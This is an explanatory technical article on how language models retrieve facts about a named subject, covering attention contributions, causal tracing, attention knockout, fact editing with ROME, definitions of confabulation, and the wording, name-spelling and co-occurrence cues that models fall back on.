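# When language models stop attending to the subject of a question and answer from context cues

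## What does it mean to answer without using the subject?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, which sets its internal numbers, called weights. The trained weights store many facts about people, places and things, so the model can answer short questions without consulting a document. Many of these answers are right, but others are wrong and read just like the right ones. Some research into these errors examines how much the answer depends on the person or thing the question is about.

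Suppose someone asks a model for the occupation of a minor stage actor whom only a few web pages mention, and the model answers "actor". It may have recalled information about this particular person stored in its weights. It may also have guessed from the wording of the question, since "actor" is a common answer to questions about occupations. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) uses this example to explain the second process, which it calls a shortcut. Both processes produce the same correct answer here, so a reader cannot tell from the text which one the model used. The difference shows only when the person has another occupation, such as botanist, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

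Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer. In (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), the subject is the entity the question is about, the relation is the property asked for, and the answer is the value of that property. Many sentences can express the same triple. A context cue is anything in the prompt, other than the identity of the subject, that makes some answers more likely. A heuristic answer is one that rests on a general regularity, such as "actor" for a question about someone's occupation.

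Models give answers that fit the relation even when they can have no fact about the subject. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented subjects for 15 relations, with 200 prompts for each, and checked Wikipedia and Wikidata to make sure the names were not real; 2,995 of the 3,000 prompts passed. When asked which country the invented "Tedoso Hall" is in, a model answered "United States". It placed the invented star "Bolo-03459" in Scorpius. Ghosal and colleagues study a different and more troubling case, in which the weights store the right answer but the model still outputs a generic one.

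### Where the subject can enter the computation

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, summarise what one layer does to the vector x at a given position:

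new x = old x + attention contribution + MLP contribution

The MLP part ("multi-layer perceptron") processes each token separately, and earlier experiments suggest that it holds much of the model's factual knowledge. The attention part consists of several parallel attention heads, and it alone passes information between tokens, always from earlier ones to later ones. The model computes the first token of its answer at the last token of the prompt. Unless the subject is itself at that position, information about it can affect the answer only if attention carries it there. According to an account that Yuksekgonul and colleagues take from earlier work, when the prompt is "LeBron James professionally plays", MLP layers retrieve "basketball" at the tokens of the name, and attention then carries it to the end of the prompt.

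Each head makes two calculations. It first decides how to divide its attention. From the vector at the current position i it computes a query, qᵢ, and from the vector at each position j up to and including i a key, kⱼ. The better the key matches the query, the larger the share that token j gets:

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₙ exp(qᵢ · kₙ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a query, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the positions that the head may draw on, so the shares add up to 1. This share is the attention weight. (It has little to do with the weights that store facts. Those stay fixed after training, whereas the model computes attention weights afresh for every prompt.)

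The second calculation settles what the head moves. It multiplies the vector at position j by two learned matrices, V and O, and scales the result by the attention weight:

cᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × (xⱼ V O)

This vector is the attention contribution from token j to token i. Its length, or norm, is the usual measure of how much the head moved from j to i. Researchers combine the contributions of a multi-token subject in different ways. Yuksekgonul and colleagues take the largest value among the tokens, while Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, add the contributions up.

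A token can receive less attention weight than another and still contribute a longer vector. Suppose that the last position can draw on only two tokens, the opening token of the prompt and the subject. The head gives the opening token a weight of 0.8 and the subject 0.2. After multiplication by V and O, the opening token's content is the vector (0, 0.1) and the subject's is (1, 0). The contributions are then (0, 0.08) and (0.2, 0). The subject's contribution is two and a half times as long as the opening token's, although its weight is only a quarter as large.

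These numbers are plausible. Transformers commonly put a large share of attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) studied five open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They found that the first token's value vector (its content after multiplication by V alone) had a median length only 0.05 to 0.30 times that of a typical token's. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, when they ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, an early transformer. The marker that separates two stretches of text drew very large attention weights but contributed little, because the heads that weighted it most tended to give it the shortest vectors.

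Length alone doesn't show whether contributions point the same way and reinforce each other or point opposite ways and cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore multiply three factors: the attention weight, the length of the moved content relative to the whole output of the head or layer, and the cosine of the angle between that content and that output. The products sum to 1. In the example above, the subject accounts for about 86% of the output and the opening token for 14%, almost the reverse of their attention weights. To test the measure, they deleted the content of the tokens that each method ranked highest and recorded how much worse four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters became at predicting text. Raw attention weights were the worst at identifying important tokens. They did not delete sink tokens, so the first token alone does not explain why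 attention weights did poorly.

### Weight, contribution and effect

"The model ignored the subject" may mean that the last position gave the subject's tokens little attention weight, that little information moved from those tokens, or that hiding the subject or replacing it with another would not have changed the answer.

The size of a contribution also doesn't determine its effect on the answer. The vector a name sends to the last position may be long but encode only "this is a person", in which case the model outputs "actor" whoever the person is. A small contribution can change which of two nearly tied answers the model gives. Information about the subject can also reach the last position indirectly. In "Where was Astrid Lindgren born?" the word "born" comes after the name, so an early layer can copy information about Lindgren into that position and a later layer can fetch it from there.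 Measuring only what moves directly from the name to the last position would miss this.

Cheang and colleagues use all three notions in one study of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They train a classifier on the attention weights from the last position to the subject, plot the norm of the subject's contribution layer by layer, and block attention from the subject (attention knockout) to see how much the next-token probabilities shift. They use the last of these to classify wrong answers. A wrong answer counts as dependent on the subject if blocking shifts the probabilities by more than it does for the average correct answer. This threshold is strict, since some correct answers normally fall below the average too, and a wrong answer below it may still depend partly on the subject. Blocking can also shift the probabilities without changing the answer, because the top answer can become less likely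 and still rank first.

The word "attention" often covers more than one of these measurements. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who call the subject a "constraint", predict a basketball player's popularity from attention weights but relate the model's accuracy to the norm of attention contributions, and describe both as attention to the constraint. This loose usage does little harm in the simplest models. Ghosal and colleagues prove their results for a transformer with one layer and one head, where the subject can reach the output only through that head, so a weight close to zero removes what the model has stored about the subject from the output. In a model with dozens of layers and many heads in each, the subject may reach the output by other routes. Attention weights in a large model are therefore weak evidence of why it gave its answer unless one of the other two measurements supports them.

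### The subject's identity and the look of its name

A clear effect from the subject's name doesn't show that the model has recalled a fact about the subject. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts South Korean citizenship for "Kye Ji-Su" because of the form of the name. Hiding the name would probably change the prediction, and the name's tokens may well contribute a lot to it. The model has used the subject by any of the three standards, but its weights need not store any facts about a person called Kye Ji-Su, because another Korean-looking name would have produced the same answer.

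In that case the model used the look of the name, whereas recalling a fact requires identifying which particular person, place or thing the name refers to. Context cues outside the name can also produce an answer. A model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" only because London often follows "was born in" in the training text. Saynova and colleagues therefore distinguish exact recall, where the model has memorised the fact, from heuristics based on such surface cues, and from guesswork, where the model produces an answer of the right type without confidence.

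Their example of an ambiguous case is "Astrid Lindgren was born in", completed with "Sweden". The model may have stored where Lindgren was born, or it may have matched a Swedish-sounding name to Sweden. Blocking attention to the name can't distinguish these explanations, because both depend on the name. Swapping the name helps only if the experimenter chooses the replacement well. Under either explanation, an English name would change the answer and another Swedish author's name would not. Asking for the town where Lindgren was born is a better test, because a Swedish-sounding name makes Sweden a likely answer but gives the model hardly any reason to produce Vimmerby.

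### What counts as a confabulation

For short factual questions, a confabulation is a fluent, specific, wrong answer given without a sign of doubt. "Actor" is a confabulation for the botanist but not for the stage actor, because there it is true, however the model arrived at it. The definition deliberately excludes mechanism, so it covers errors with different causes. Cheang and colleagues contrast two prompts. A model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" probably has nothing stored about her, while a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago draws on a strong, genuine association between him and the city. Both answers are confabulations, but only the first might have been given without using the subject.

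This usage is close to the one in the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency. The profile uses "confabulation" for false content presented confidently and treats "hallucination" as the colloquial term. Its definition is somewhat wider, since it also includes output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the model's earlier output.

Researchers tend to define confabulation more narrowly, but in incompatible ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently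 because it learned them from bad data. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) almost reverses this definition, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. It calls an error a confabulation only if the model stays wrong, and never expresses uncertainty, under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting tested. If any variant produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". If none does but the model admits doubt under at least one, the paper classes the error as expressed uncertainty, which it does not count as hallucination.

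A third scheme from 2026 uses only the text of the question and answer. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) uses a separate program to turn sentences into points in space, and reserves "confabulation" for answers that land outside the region of plausible replies, such as invented institutions or mechanisms. Failure to follow a supplied document is a different type, as is a factual error inside the right frame, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. Under this scheme, answering "actor" for the botanist is an ordinary factual error, as most heuristic answers to short questions would be.

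The counts depend greatly on the definition. Kim and colleagues classified the wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B gave to trivia questions, using about ten rewordings of each question. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations by their definition and 62% were semantic illusions. When one instruction invited the model to answer that it didn't know, the share of confabulations fell to 4% and the share of expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

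The semantic illusions may not be facts that the model had stored and failed to use, so they may not be good examples of the error that Ghosal and colleagues describe. Kim and colleagues offer their test only as a practical stand-in for accessible knowledge, and the results justify their caution. With 30 rewordings, the median question in this group drew a correct answer on only 17% of them from Gemma and 13% from Llama. A model that guessed afresh each time would sometimes score that well by luck if the relation had few likely answers.

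## How does a model retrieve a fact about a named subject?

Many language models complete the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". GPT models split the name into four tokens, "The", "Space", "Need" and "le", and five more tokens follow it. The model computes its answer at the last token, "of", so information about the Space Needle has to get there from the name.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe three steps. In the early layers, MLPs add a range of attributes to the vector at the subject's last token, here "le", the only token of the name that can draw on all the others. Next, information about the relation travels from "is in the city of" to the last position. The last position then uses this information as a query, and attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching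 attribute from the subject's vector. Later papers sometimes divide the steps slightly differently. For example, Cheang and colleagues describe middle attention layers carrying the subject's information to the last position, where upper layers extract the answer.

In a prompt like this one, the first step has to load many of the subject's attributes at once, and it happens in the early layers. Tokens draw only on earlier tokens, so the vector at "le" cannot depend on whether the rest of the sentence asks for a city, an architect or a height. The model selects the relevant attribute later.

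### Causal tracing

The evidence for the first step comes largely from causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They run the model three times on each prompt. The clean run is an ordinary one, in which they save every vector the model computes. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, which destroys much of the information about the subject and usually the right answer with it. In the third run they add noise again but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute everything after that point as usual. The effect of that vector is the amount of the answer's probability that returns:

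indirect effect = P(answer | noise, one vector restored) − P(answer | noise)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a trace of the Space Needle prompt in which "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring some vector raised the corrupted run's probability to 0.5, the indirect effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the probability the noise had removed.

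Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. They also found strong effects at the last position in the final layers, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from that position.

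To find out which part of the layer was responsible, they restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. They then restored vectors in the lowest layers while keeping the later MLP outputs at that token corrupted. Most of the recovery disappeared, which did not happen when they kept the attention outputs corrupted instead. The early vectors evidently help because the middle MLPs process them further.

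Meng and colleagues inferred from this that each middle MLP layer takes in a vector that encodes the subject and adds remembered properties to it, and that attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated result to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. This second claim goes well beyond what the traces show and became more disputed than the first.

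### Attention knockout

Causal tracing shows where a vector holds enough information to restore the answer, but not when that information moves. Geva and colleagues devised attention knockout to find out when it moves. Before a head converts its query-key scores into attention weights, they set the scores for chosen tokens to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those tokens get no weight and the remaining tokens share all of it. They blocked several neighbouring layers at a time (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J), because information blocked at one layer may move at the next.

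The experiment used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Information about the relation reached the last position in earlier layers than information about the subject, regardless of their order in the prompt. These drops are relative, so a 60% drop takes a probability of 0.5 to 0.2. They probably understate how much the answer depends on the subject, because later tokens may have picked up information about it before the blocked layers.

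The same paper examined what the subject's last token holds. The researchers converted its vector at each layer into a ranking of the model's vocabulary, took the top 50 tokens, and counted how many occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to almost half. Cancelling the updates from ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced it by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. The measure captures association with the subject, not necessarily facts about it. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

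In the last step, attention adds information to the last position. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention layer's update ranked the final answer above every other token. In the subject's own vector, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at that point, so the attention heads were selecting it from many candidates. Some of the knowledge seems to be stored in the heads themselves. Among the cases where an update ranked the answer first, a head's parameters linked the subject's tokens to the answer in 30% for GPT-2 and 39% for GPT-J.

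Attention still promoted the answer in 30.2% of prompts when the subject was blocked. Information about the subject may have already reached later tokens, or the relation alone may have suggested a common answer. Knockout can't separate these explanations. Saynova and colleagues later found that samples chosen only because the model answered correctly mix recall with guessing.

### Adding up the subject and the relation

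In the three-step account, the relation serves as a query. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that the relation also promotes certain answers regardless of the subject.

Their method calculates how much each attention head contributes to the score of each candidate answer, and splits that contribution among the tokens the head read from. These scores, called logits, are assigned to every token in the model's vocabulary and then converted into probabilities. The contributions can be separated because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, and the conversion from the final vector to scores is approximately linear. They did this mainly in Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a small handwritten set of facts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions.

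A subject head is an attention head whose contribution to the right answer's score, for a given relation, comes more than ten times as much from the subject's tokens as from the relation's. Such heads extract attributes of the subject even when the question is about something else. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads have the opposite ratio. For "has the capital city", they raise the scores of many cities by nearly the same amounts whichever country the prompt names. Mixed heads draw on both the subject's and the relation's tokens. The MLP layers at the last position also raise the scores of all the answers that fit the relation, without favouring the right one. The right answer wins because it is the only answer that both the subject and the relation support.

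An example with invented scores shows how the sum works. Suppose a prompt asks for the occupation of a Swedish botanist.

| Candidate | From the subject | From the relation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| botanist | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Sweden | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| actor | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| politician | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The model would answer "Sweden" from the subject's points alone and "actor" from the relation's points alone. The two sets of points together give "botanist", with a probability of 68% if these are the only candidates. Without the subject's points, "actor" leads with 61%. This answer is wrong but fits the question, and its probability is almost as high as the right answer's was. "Actor" already overtakes "botanist" when the subject's points shrink to less than 37.5% of their original size.

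In a real model, the two columns are not fully independent, because some information about the subject reaches the relation's tokens before any head reads them. Chughtai and colleagues found preliminary evidence that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Removing one part could also change what later layers add.

More recent work suggests that the relation has more influence on what the model reads from the subject. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines prompts that tie a fact to a particular year. Changing the relation changed which heads read from the subject's last token, and the heads that responded most to the relation helped produce the correct answer. This fits the idea of a query better than the idea of heads that extract the same attribute whatever the question, although Chughtai and colleagues allowed that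 the relation can alter how strongly a subject head attends. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds relation-specific signals in individual heads. Their concentration varies with the range of answers the relation allows. Direct evidence that the scores add up in this way still comes mainly from Pythia-2.8b, with brief checks on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia.

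### Tests on newer models

Later evidence supports this order of events. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested two Llama models, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2 by copying the vector at the last position from one prompt into another. In one example, the receiving prompt is about the capital of France. If the vector comes from a prompt about the language of France and the model answers "French", the vector controls the relation. If it comes from a prompt about the capital of Japan and the model answers "Tokyo", the vector controls the subject too. Control over the relation appeared 10 to 16 layers before control over the subject, a gap of 31% to 44% of the model's depth. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, control over the relation appeared at layer 10 and control over the subject at layer 20.

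Agarwal also copied a vector from a prompt about the language of Japan into the prompt about the capital of France. The output was mostly "French" after copying in the middle layers and "Japanese" after copying in the late layers. So for much of the computation, the last position has settled what type of answer to give but not which one. If the subject's information failed to arrive after that, the model would have to answer from the relation alone, as in the example of the botanist, though Agarwal did not test that case.

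The subject's information was available at its own token from the start. Copying that token's vector from another prompt switched the answer 90% to 100% of the time in the early and middle layers. This is expected at the very first layers, where copying the vector amounts to replacing the word, but it kept working through the middle layers. In the late layers, after the information had moved elsewhere, copying switched the answer only 2% to 4% of the time. The prompts were simple templates, and only three of the eight types asked for facts (capitals, languages and chemical symbols). The others asked for things like plurals and past tenses.

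The role of early MLPs is less uniform across models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts for each. GPT and Llama models mostly showed the familiar pattern. In Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs also recovered much of the answer's probability, and the researchers conclude that these models rely more on attention than on MLPs to recall facts. Their results are mixed. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, holding the most influential MLP layer to its corrupted output reduced the recovered effect by 84%, while doing the same to the most influential attention layer reduced it by only 8%. Choe and colleagues attribute the small drop to information bypassing the blocked attention layer. When they set outputs to zero in a third test, attention again appeared important in most of the Qwen models,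 but also in Llama-3.2-3B. Together, the results suggest that Qwen models use early attention in addition to MLPs rather than in their place.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports similar results from tracing facts in four models, including diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. Qwen and a diffusion model built from it showed some early attention as well.

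The early layers build up the subject's vector in a more complicated way than the original account implied. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested 2,000 facts that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly and 2,000 that Qwen3 8B answered correctly. They froze the subject's vector at each layer in turn, starting from the bottom, fed it to all the layers above, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model gave the right answer. On average this was around layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen, so the enrichment finishes early. They then searched for the smallest set of layers that the subject had to pass through. A typical set had several layers, and 33% of Llama's sets and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer along the way.

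For more than 80% of the facts in each model, the search also found a second set of layers, longer and deeper than the first, that could serve the same function. Nobody knows whether the models use these backups in ordinary operation, because the method finds them only by intervening. When the researchers supplied only the finished vector to the upper layers and replaced everything before it with data about another subject, recall failed for 44.5% of the facts in Llama and 56% in Qwen. Information evidently often passes from the subject to later tokens at several stages, so a measurement at one layer can miss part of the transfer.

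Cheang and colleagues found the same overall flow of information in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B both when the models answered correctly and when they gave wrong answers that depended strongly on the subject, so a model can go through all three steps and still be wrong.

The account does not carry over directly to pictures. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compares text models with LLaVA-style models, which feed an image into a language model to answer questions about it. The text models had both the early and the late site, but the LLaVA-style models had only the late one, even though their language component uses the early site when given only text.

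### Locating a fact and editing it

If a middle MLP layer stores a fact, changing that layer should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called ROME, which treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key k is the activity inside the MLP at the subject's last token, averaged over a number of texts that end with the subject. The value v is a vector chosen so that the model gives a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. ROME then replaces W with

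W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C records how keys are distributed in ordinary text and limits the damage to other memories. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. On a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer managed 99.6%, however, so a successful edit does not in itself show that the tracing had found the right place.

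For 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, Hase and colleagues compared the strength of the causal trace at each layer with the success of an edit there. Many facts traced to layers outside the range that editing methods normally change, yet edits within that range worked. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding trace strength raised this to 94.8%.

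ROME succeeded so often at nearly every layer that there was little variation to explain within a layer. But the finding also held for other editing methods and other aims, including erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

This undermines using tracing to choose where to edit, and using successful edits to confirm a trace. Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows which vectors carry a fact as the model runs, whereas editing depends on where a change can override that fact, which may be possible in many layers. They do not reject the traces themselves. Hochman and colleagues suggest a reason why edits could work in many layers. If the subject's vector must go through several transformations, an edit can succeed by disrupting any one of them. The objection does not apply to the knockout results, which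 concern how information moves between tokens, not the weights that store it.

Another experiment gives more reason to distrust edits as evidence of location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make the model Alpaca-7B more truthful by changing the output of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With the best possible change to each set, 16 random heads often worked as well as the 16 that a standard method had selected. Of the 24 heads they tried one at a time, five each worked as well as fine-tuning the attention layers throughout the model. The experiment targeted truthfulness in general rather than a particular fact, but the same logical problem applies to editing facts.

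Guo, Syed and colleagues give the best reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024). They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide. In Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, editing the parts that such methods pick out often did no better than editing the whole model. They instead looked for the MLPs that enrich the subject's vector. For athletes, they trained a classifier on each layer to predict the athlete's sport and selected the layers where its accuracy rose sharply. They then edited those layers to change the sport the model gives for 16 or 64 athletes.

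All the methods could make the model give the new answer to the original prompt, but on multiple-choice questions, edits to the enrichment layers produced that answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits elsewhere. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the old answers came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the enrichment layers. This supports the first step of the recall account, because changing the layers that load a subject's attributes alters the fact more thoroughly than changing those that read it out. The advantage was much smaller when the researchers reassigned every player of one sport to golf, a broader task on which most choices of layers did about equally well.

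## What do models answer from when they do not retrieve the fact?

When too little information about the subject reaches the last position, a language model still produces an answer, based on other cues in the prompt. To identify these cues, researchers usually change one feature of the prompt and check whether the answer changes. Much of the early work used BERT, which fills in blanks in a sentence instead of continuing it, so those results are mostly of historical interest. Later experiments show that similar cues still affect newer models, though larger models depend on some of them less.

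### The wording of the question

The most direct test is to remove the subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, gave BERT-large sentences such as "___ was born in ___", with both the person and the place left blank. They compared the distribution of its answers with the distribution when the subject was named. The correlation was above 0.6 for more than half of the 41 relations, so the wording alone strongly influenced which answers the model gave and how often.

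In their second test, Cao and colleagues kept the relations but changed the facts. In LAMA, a widely used set of fill-in-the-blank questions, the five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of its questions on average. They built another set, WIKI-UNI, in which every answer to a relation appears equally often, so the top five cover only 8%. BERT's predictions stayed almost as concentrated. Its five most common predictions covered 58% of the LAMA questions and 52% of the WIKI-UNI ones, and the share it got right fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

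Cao and colleagues conclude that BERT's answers were mostly guesses based on the wording, with a moderate influence from the subject. That influence was still considerable, since giving the same answer to every question about a relation would score at most about 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, a tenth of BERT's score. Changing the wording could also raise the score without any gain in knowledge. On questions about where someone worked, BERT got 11% right with "x used to work in y" and 40% with "x was born in y", because the guesses produced by the second wording happened to match the test's answers.

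*PretrainRL* (2026) explains how training could produce this bias. Suppose two facts share a relation, and one appears hundreds of times as often as the other in the training text. A model can substantially reduce its training error by making the frequent answer likely whenever that relation appears, whoever the subject is. The correct answer for the rare fact then has to compete with the frequent one. This argument is about the training objective, but it fits the generic answers that Lu and colleagues got for invented subjects.

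### The look of the name

BERT got some answers right by guessing from the spelling of names. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, asked it for the native languages of French-speaking actors. It correctly answered "French" for Jean Marais, but answered "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez and "English" for Annick Alane.

To measure how much such guesses contributed, they removed questions whose answers could be guessed from a name. One filter deleted every question whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. The other used BERT to predict the language, city or country associated with each part of a person's name, and deleted the question if the right answer was among the top three predictions. The smaller BERT model's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. Most of the drop therefore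 came from questions that contained their own answer, and the rest from associations such as Marais with French.

Poerner and colleagues checked whether the questions that survived the filters were simply harder. They replaced the name with a vector learned from Wikipedia, which identifies the entity but doesn't contain its spelling. This version scored 29.1% on all the questions and 28.2% on those left after filtering, so the filtering had hardly made the questions more difficult for a model without access to the name. Later datasets separate name-based guesses from recall in newer models, fact by fact.

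### Co-occurrence, fame and order

A model can also use the subject's identity without retrieving the fact. Asked who owns Bell Labs, GPT-J answered "Google". The right answer in the test was Nokia, but in the Pile, GPT-J's training data, Bell Labs appears with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted such pairs for the LAMA questions and found that in 38% of GPT-J's errors, the model preferred a word that co-occurs with the subject more often than the right answer does.

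The proportion was necessarily 0% when the right answer was the word that appeared with the subject most often, and it was 95% when the two never appeared together. Part of this rise is arithmetic, because a right answer that rarely appears with the subject has many more words ranked above it. A simple lookup that involves no language model better indicates how many questions co-occurrence alone can answer. Among all the answers to a relation, it picks the one that shares the most documents with the subject. It got about 60% of the questions right, as many as GPT-J did with the same candidates.

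Kang and Choi found the same correlation between co-occurrence and accuracy in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the Pile as a stand-in for training data they could not inspect. The correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, because documents that mention both Canada and Ottawa often state that Ottawa is the capital, which gives a model more chances to learn the fact. The errors are stronger evidence, because the model gave a word that often appears with the subject instead of the correct answer. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, attribute models' trouble learning new facts from fine-tuning on a few texts to a similar bias. Errors like the one about Bell Labs may depend strongly on the subject, and Cheang and colleagues rarely found subject-dependent errors for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had few readers.

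For newer models, the most careful measurements come from comparison questions. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. They also asked for each river's length separately. Comparing the numbers the models gave produced the right answer much more often than asking them directly, so the models had knowledge they failed to use.

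The researchers then selected questions so that each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues, and compared accuracy when a cue was helpful and when it was misleading. The order of the two names mattered most. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. Fame raised accuracy by a factor of 1.1 to 1.25 when the more popular item was also the larger one. A helpful association between the name and adjectives such as "longest" raised accuracy by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.15.

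The accuracy of a model's own numbers made more difference in larger models, up to a factor of about 1.5. Models with 32 billion parameters used their own numbers selectively, when these were more accurate, but models with 7 or 8 billion did not. Models of all sizes followed their own numbers more closely when they reasoned in writing before answering. The size of these effects may not carry over to simple recall, because choosing between two named rivers is easier to bias than producing a birthplace from memory. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a related effect in multiple-choice questions, where well-known but wrong options lower accuracy.

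### Text placed before the question

Words unrelated to the subject can also affect the answer. Llama-3.1-8B completes "Greece is located on the continent of" with "Europe", but if the prompt begins with "Iraq is located on the continent of Asia", it ranks "Asia" first. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that added text can have an effect even when it is on a different topic. Putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of a mango's flesh made "Promotion" a more likely answer.

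Contextual entrainment is the tendency of a token that has already appeared in the prompt to become more probable as output, regardless of its meaning. It occurred in all five models tested, GPT-2 XL and four Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Tokens added to the prompt typically had a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001 beforehand, which could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. Even the largest of these increases would raise a random word's probability to only about 0.1, so the model would seldom output that word instead of a fact it recalls with confidence. The effect could matter more when the most probable answers have similar probabilities.

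Meaning affects the size of the increase. "Africa" gained more from the false sentence "Japan is in Africa" than "Asia" did from the true one. The added text can also help the model answer correctly. Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but continued it with "Spanish" when a sentence about Russia and Russian came first.

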